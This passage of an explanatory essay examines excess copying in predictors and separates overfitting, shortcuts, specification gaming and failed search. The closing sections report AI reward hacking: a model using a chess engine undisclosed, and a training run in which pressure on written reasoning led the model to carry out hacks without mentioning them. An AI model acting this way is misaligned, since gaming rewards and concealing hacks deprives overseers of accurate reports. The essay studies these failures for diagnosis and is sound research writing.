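The new models remained almost perfect up to 5,000 letters. Just past 5,005, accuracy on random letters dropped below 1 percent, as expected if the models were using the remainders. These scores were measured with teacher forcing, so a model never had to recover from its own errors. Guo and colleagues have not yet tried the method in a general language model.

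Ordinary prose seldom causes such trouble. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, found that four models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly. When the models had to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of shuffled "lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use as filler, errors began mainly after tokens that occurred several times, followed by different tokens, where a matching rule has more than one candidate.

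### Excess copying

Matching is useful on a newspaper article and a shortcut on a run of b's, so the copying method alone can't tell us whether there is a fault. A better criterion compares two probabilities:

excess = q(c | x) − p(c | x)

Here x is the input, c is the word a copying rule would return, q is the probability the predictor gives to c, and p is the true probability that c comes next. Copying is a fault to the extent that the excess is positive. A negative excess means the predictor copies too little, as HAPAX appears to do.

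| Case | Copied word | Predictor | True | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline formula that repeats the first word | "Greens" | 1 | near 0 | near 1 |
| Best copying mixture in the log-loss example | word at the chosen position | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Two-letter matching on "a b c a b c a b d" | "c" as the last letter | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Model that overruns after copying 300 b's | another "b" | near 1 | 0 | near 1 |

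The copy rate alone can't distinguish useful copying from a shortcut. The predictor in the second row has a copy rate of 100 percent, but it gives the copied word exactly the right probability.

Tests that use names can make the fault look larger than it is. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested the language model Pythia-160M on sentences in which one of two names occurs twice. In one, Mary and John go to a shop and the text ends at "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". Early in its training, the model gave the repeated name an average probability of 0.0238 and the right name 0.0118, and it ranked the right name higher in only 31.7 percent of sentences. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling in the same period, so the loss curve did not reveal the problem. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of certain copying heads with an average,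 the model moved towards the right name, which shows that its preference for the repeated name was partly due to copying.

By the criterion, though, the excess on "John" is only about 0.02, since almost nobody gives a drink to himself in such a sentence. The larger error is that the model gives "Mary" a probability of about 1 percent when it is a very likely continuation. Both names are already in the input, so the model needs to copy more, but from the right place. Later in training, it developed an attention head that lowers the probability of the repeated name, and then chose "Mary" nearly every time.

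Copying a recent word can be a mistake in a fixed phrase. After "All's fair in love and", anyone who knows the saying expects "war", not a second "love". In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found a head in GPT-2 small that corrects this sort of error. When earlier layers predict a word that is already in the input, the head attends to that word and lowers its probability. They estimate that this accounts for 76.9 percent of the head's effect on ordinary text. It also brings the model's probabilities closer to the true ones. Training on log loss encourages such corrections because, as the copying mixture showed, the loss is lowest when the copied word gets its true probability.

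Accuracy may not distinguish useful copying from a shortcut. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small model with a similar head. Removing the head left accuracy unchanged but raised the loss slightly.

In code, copying is usually right, because replacing a variable name such as "total_cost" with a synonym would break the program. But a high probability on a repeated word is not always due to copying. A model trained on Java can predict "void" after "public static" even when the full phrase hasn't appeared earlier in the input. The criterion applies in both cases, because it depends only on whether the probability is too high.

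Loops, where a language model repeats a phrase over and over, are harder to judge. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two explanations, repetition in the training text and copying circuits in the network. The circuits clearly matter, since disabling the top 3 percent of induction heads sharply reduced repetitive output in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), though disabling more brought some of it back. But once a phrase has occurred five times in a row, a sixth may really be likely, because such text is often lyrics or a list. Excess copying is probably greatest at the first unwarranted repeat and smaller after that, even though the output looks worse and worse.

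### Estimating the true probability

Exact copying is the easy case, because the right continuation is certain. In ordinary text, the tester has to estimate p.

One way to estimate how likely the copied word is to come next is to ask people to continue the text and measure the share who give that word, which psychologists call its cloze probability. This requires many participants when the word is rare. If none of 40 people gives the copied word, its true share could still be as high as 9 percent. People's guesses may also differ from what writers actually write. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) found major mismatches between people's answers and the predictions of even the best-matching Pythia model. These mismatches don't show whether the model's or people's probabilities are closer to real text.

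A cheaper method uses held-out text. The tester fixes a copying rule in advance, such as "the word that followed the latest match", and records the probability the predictor gives to that word at many places. The average of these probabilities should equal the share of places where the word really came next. This gives the average excess for a group of places, not the excess at any one of them, so the choice of groups matters. Here is an invented example:

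| Kind of text | Places | Average probability on the copied word | Share where it came next | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 200 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Fixed phrases | 200 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Code | 600 | 0.80 | 0.92 | −0.12 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 |

Overall the predictor seems perfectly calibrated, but it copies too much in names and phrases and too little in code. With a sample of 200 places, the 45 percent figure for names is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so an excess of 15 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

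The groups should also resemble the text that people will use the predictor on. For example, the arithmetic models that returned the last number in their working would show almost no excess on ordinary problems, because that number is the answer. The excess appears only when there is a distractor.

A predictor that returns a single word, like the evolved headline formulas, in effect gives that word a probability of 1, so it would show an excess whenever the next word is uncertain, even if copying was the best available guess. A fairer test for such a predictor is whether some other word was clearly more likely than the copied one, as in the headlines. This test doesn't require an exact probability for either word.

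## Deciding what kind of fault it is

Once a tester knows that a predictor copies too much, someone has to decide whether to change the amount of data, the kind of data, the score or the search. A wrong guess can waste a lot of work. Evolving formulas for ten times as long won't help if the score doesn't separate a copier from a better predictor, and a new score is no use if the search could never have reached the right rule.

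### Four possible faults

Overfitting is the most familiar kind of fault. A predictor overfits when it does well on its training examples but clearly worse on new examples of the same kind, because it has learned patterns that occur in the training set by chance.

A shortcut passes that test. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on the training data and on new data from the same source, but fail on systematically different data where the intended rule would still work. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance when the shapes changed places, because it had learned location,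 not shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original layout, since the moons were smaller. Tests on similar pictures cannot reveal whether a network uses shape, location or the number of white pixels.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its subject as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Digital evolution has produced many examples, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand anecdotes about surprises of this and other kinds. One concerns GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving them, using the number of tests passed as the fitness. The tests for a faulty sorting program checked whether the output was in order, so GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains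 nothing out of order.

The remaining possibility is a failed search, where the intended rule would have scored higher but the search never found it. The search may have stopped too early. The population may also be stuck, or the programs may be unable to express the rule, and in those two cases extra time won't help.

### Three questions

These questions separate the four faults:

1. Does the rule score as well as the intended solution would, under the score used in training?
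2. Does it fail on data like the training data, or only on changed data?
3. Would a better search under the same score remove it?

"Fail" in the second question means failing at the task the designers had in mind, whatever the score.

| Fault | Scores as well as the intended solution? | Where it fails | Would a better search help? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Yes, in training | New data like the training data | No, it may make things worse | More data or simpler programs |
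| Shortcut | Yes, or nearly | Only changed data | Usually not | Training data that separate the cue from the answer |
| Specification gaming | Yes, or better | Even the training data | No, it may make things worse | A different score |
| Failed search | No | Training data and new data | Yes | A longer or different search, or easier examples first |

Overfitting and gaming can both produce useless output on new data that resemble the training data. An overfitted predictor's score also falls on such data, while a gamed score stays high. For example, GenProg's empty list would pass the same tests on any list of numbers.

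The second question is the cheapest to answer, with a held-out sample and some altered inputs. Geirhos and colleagues ask that altered data differ clearly from the training data and still have a well-defined right answer. (They also want most current models to struggle on the data, but that matters to people building a public benchmark, not to someone checking one predictor.)

The first question is harder to answer, because anyone who had the intended solution would use it. A practical alternative is to train a different kind of model on the same score. If that model scores much higher, the original search missed a higher-scoring solution, which also largely answers the third question.

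### The questions applied to four cases

| Case | Scores as well as the intended solution? | Where it fails | Would a better search remove it? | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline formulas in 50 and 100 dimensions | Probably not | Ordinary headlines | Probably, with other kinds of formula | Failed search, with a gap in the score |
| Small models that copy the last number in arithmetic | Yes, on ordinary problems | Altered working | Probably not | Shortcut |
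| Path-star models | No | Graphs like the training graphs | Yes | Failed search |
| Copycat policies, which repeat the last action | Nearly | Situations they create by acting | Probably not | Shortcut, with a poor choice of score |

Arithmetic is the clearest case. When Liu let the three small models write their own working, they were right at least 99 percent of the time if the last number was the right answer, and at most 3 percent if it wasn't. Copying the last number therefore causes almost no errors on ordinary problems, which leaves little for training to correct.

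Liu also found the copying in versions of the models without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. When every other number in the working was corrupted, keeping the right answer there raised accuracy by 73 percentage points for Qwen, 97.5 for Llama (which also saw four worked examples) and 33.5 for Gemma. So instruction tuning didn't create the shortcut, although it strengthened it in Gemma. Given this diagnosis, the models should be trained on problems in which the last number is often not the answer, for instance because a remark about another quantity follows it. For people who must use these small models as they are, Liu recommends checking the final answer instead of grading the steps.

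The path-star case differs because the intended solution has the better score, although those models also learned an easy lookup. In the small example with three paths, guessing the first step gives a loss of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, which averages 0.53 bits per number over the three numbers after the start. Working backwards from the goal gives a loss of zero. Overfitting doesn't explain the failure either because, as Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, a model could fit the easy numbers by the lookup even with unlimited training data.

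The puzzle's creators blame teacher forcing and next-word training. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) explains that they offered the puzzle as a counterexample to the idea that next-word training is enough to learn any task. By the three questions, though, the better solution does score better on the objective, and the fault is that training fails to reach it. This fits Frydenlund's later finding that models could learn the puzzle with the lookup still available if they were also trained on easier versions. Teacher forcing still matters in this explanation, because it removes most of the errors that could have guided training towards the better solution.

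The copycat policies are a mixed case. Copying the expert's last action is a shortcut, because it does well on held-out recordings but fails once the program's own actions decide what it sees next. The score was also a poor guide, since prediction error ranked Wen and colleagues' Hopper programs in the wrong order. Collecting the expert's answers in situations the program has reached addresses the shortcut, and judging programs by how well they drive or walk addresses the scoring problem.

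### The headline predictor, argued both ways

One reason to think the search failed is that the formulas scored poorly in 100 dimensions, where the best had a fitness close to that of a rule that repeats the first word. A program that games a score should do well on it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to a badly specified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that a weak algorithm may miss a loophole that a strong one would find.

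It also helps to work out what a perfect search would have returned under the same fitness. The output vector with the highest expected cosine points in the direction of the average next word,

v ∝ p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …

where each e is the vector of a possible ending, scaled to length 1, and each p is its probability. If the endings are perpendicular to one another, the cosine between v and ending i is

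pᵢ / √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

so the likeliest ending comes closest. Suppose "Greens renew call for tax" continues with "review" half the time, "reform" 30 percent of the time and "cuts" 20 percent. The cosines are then 0.81, 0.49 and 0.32, and the decoder prints "review". Real endings are not perpendicular, but nothing in this calculation favours "Greens". A good enough search should have got rid of most of the copying without any change to the fitness measure.

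On the other side, the fitness calculation never included the printed word. In the earlier example, where two words of the same headline had an average cosine of 0.35, the average of the five input words scored 0.51. If the decoder turns that average into one of the five words, the printed word scores only 0.35, the same as a formula that is just one input word. The 0.16 gained during evolution would be lost in decoding.

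Because of this gap, even a search that found the vector with the best possible fitness could produce a nonsense headline. With 50 equally likely endings, each has a cosine of only 0.14 with that vector. The closest of 100,000 random 100-dimensional word vectors has a cosine of about 0.41 with it, so the decoder could easily print an unrelated word.

The failed search seems to be the main fault, because it explains why the output was a mixture of input words. The gap in the score meant that evolution did not select against mixtures that decode to a copy. Closing that gap alone would probably not be enough to stop the copying, because a copied word still gets partial credit for being related to the true one.

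Running the same search for longer would probably not help either. Manzoni and colleagues saw no substantial rise in the best fitness after 100,000 evaluations, and changing their other settings made no significant difference. The problem may be that the formulas can only combine vectors one component at a time. The researchers suggest adding rotations and other linear transformations, which mix the components.

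Fitting a separate table of weights for each of the five input positions would test both explanations. Each table transforms the vector of the word at its position, and the sum of the results predicts the sixth vector. In 100 dimensions, each number of the output depends on 500 weights, and the full set of 267,292 headlines is more than large enough to estimate them. If this predictor has a much higher fitness than the formulas and stops copying, the search was at fault. The score was at fault if the fitness is much higher but the predictor still prints input words.

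Manzoni and colleagues mention another idea for the score as future work, which is to evolve a second population of programs to tell real headlines from completed ones. If those programs worked from the printed words, they could easily catch a headline that ended with its own first word.

### Does gaming need an agent that seeks reward?

"Gaming" suggests someone who wants a reward and looks for an easy way to get it. In that sense, an evolved formula can't game anything, because it doesn't receive its fitness as an input.

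It seems best to drop the requirement that something was looking for the loophole, because the loophole and the remedy are the same either way. GenProg is a good counterexample to the requirement. Lehman and colleagues note that evolution has no foresight or intentions, and no program in GenProg's population was trying to pass a test. Programs that returned an empty list passed more tests and so left more offspring. The definition by Krakovna and colleagues also mentions only behaviour and outcomes.

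But the remedy does depend on whether the program can read its instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played chess against a strong opponent. Astra was told that the game would evaluate its ability. It used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang thought that "your ability" could reasonably include the available tools, so the next prompt defined it as the model's own knowledge and reasoning. Astra then used the engine in none of 5 attempts.

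With only five attempts, the exact 95 percent interval for the new rate runs from 0 to 52 percent. The interval for the original rate starts at 83 percent, so the drop is real. Clearer wording changed what Astra did, but GenProg can't use an explanation of what sorting is for, so someone has to add a test that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

If the original request allowed tools, Hoang's result also makes it unclear whether Astra had been gaming at all. Krakovna and colleagues concede that unexpected solutions range from welcome to unwelcome, with no objective way to divide them, so it helps to write down the intended outcome before testing. There is little doubt that the headline predictor's solution is unwelcome, because nobody wants headlines like "Greens renew call for tax Greens".

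### Are these all the same fault?

Geirhos and colleagues treat many failures of machine learning, including the gaming of rewards, as symptoms of shortcut learning. One of their examples is a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it could never lose.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small simulated worlds, each with a reward that the agent receives and a hidden measure of what the designers want. They call a problem a specification problem if the two differ, and a robustness problem if the two agree and the difficulty lies elsewhere, such as in a change of surroundings.

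Some cases fit both descriptions. In another anecdote from Lehman and colleagues, researchers evolved networks that were supposed to learn, during their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. The experiment happened to alternate food and poison, and the best networks ignored the objects and did the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. This closely resembles a position copier, since the output depends on one fixed part of the input, but with the answer reversed.

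Lehman and colleagues list this case under badly specified fitness functions. It also fits Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut, because the rule works on any sequence that alternates and fails on one that doesn't. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, so by their usage the case can be both a specification fault and a shortcut. The difference in names doesn't matter here, since presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

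The name matters in the GenProg case because someone who took the empty list for an ordinary shortcut might add longer or more varied lists to the tests, and the same program would still pass them all. The broad view also doesn't easily cover a failed search, in which the score already favours the intended rule. All these faults involve a rule that was easier to find than the one people wanted, but that description doesn't show what to fix.

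### How far current language models rely on surface cues

In an early example cited by Geirhos and colleagues, the 2018 language model BERT did better than chance on a data set of arguments by noticing whether the word "not" was present. The models that Elazar and colleagues tested in 2023 often ignored one of two sentences. A 2024 survey by Song and colleagues listed many such cues in much larger models.

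Results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed. The models that Balepur and colleagues tested in 2025 often answered without seeing the question by inferring what it was, so they were not simply relying on a surface cue. In Liu's 2026 experiments, copying was much weaker in the models with 7 to 8 billion weights than in the smallest ones. When Xu and Gao moved a cue in 2026, GPT-4.1 lost far less accuracy than the four models trained on data with that cue.

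The last comparison is probably the most useful for someone who has trained their own predictor, because a general model has had much less opportunity to learn the accidental patterns in that person's data set. More data from the same source won't necessarily help, since Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large data sets usually contain such patterns.

The leading general models of June 2026 still copied input words inappropriately in some cases, as their copying errors on repetitive strings showed. This weakness is narrow, and little can be inferred from it about how these models handle ordinary prose.

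### Gaming in current language models

By late 2026, specification gaming had become the more prominent problem in large language models. Developers now train these models with rewards for completing tasks, such as writing code that passes tests, and a model can sometimes earn the reward without doing the task. Researchers usually call this reward hacking.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from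 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, so that for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would fall only from about 89 to 80, while the number it left unmentioned would rise from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to leave hacks unmentioned.

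Reward hacking can be harder to detect than position copying. A position copier's output depends on one place in the input, so a list of 50 outputs is usually enough to expose it, and its score is often mediocre. A reward hack can look different on every task and earn full marks each time. The model's copy rate may be zero, and moving words around in the input may reveal nothing. Detecting the hack requires a check that was not part of the reward, such as tests the model had no access to in training.

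Still, a remedy can easily hide either fault. Training on the reasoning reduced talk of hacking but left the hacks in place. Similarly, forbidding the decoder to return input words would leave the headline formula's vector unchanged. The newest models may behave better. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a finding that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.
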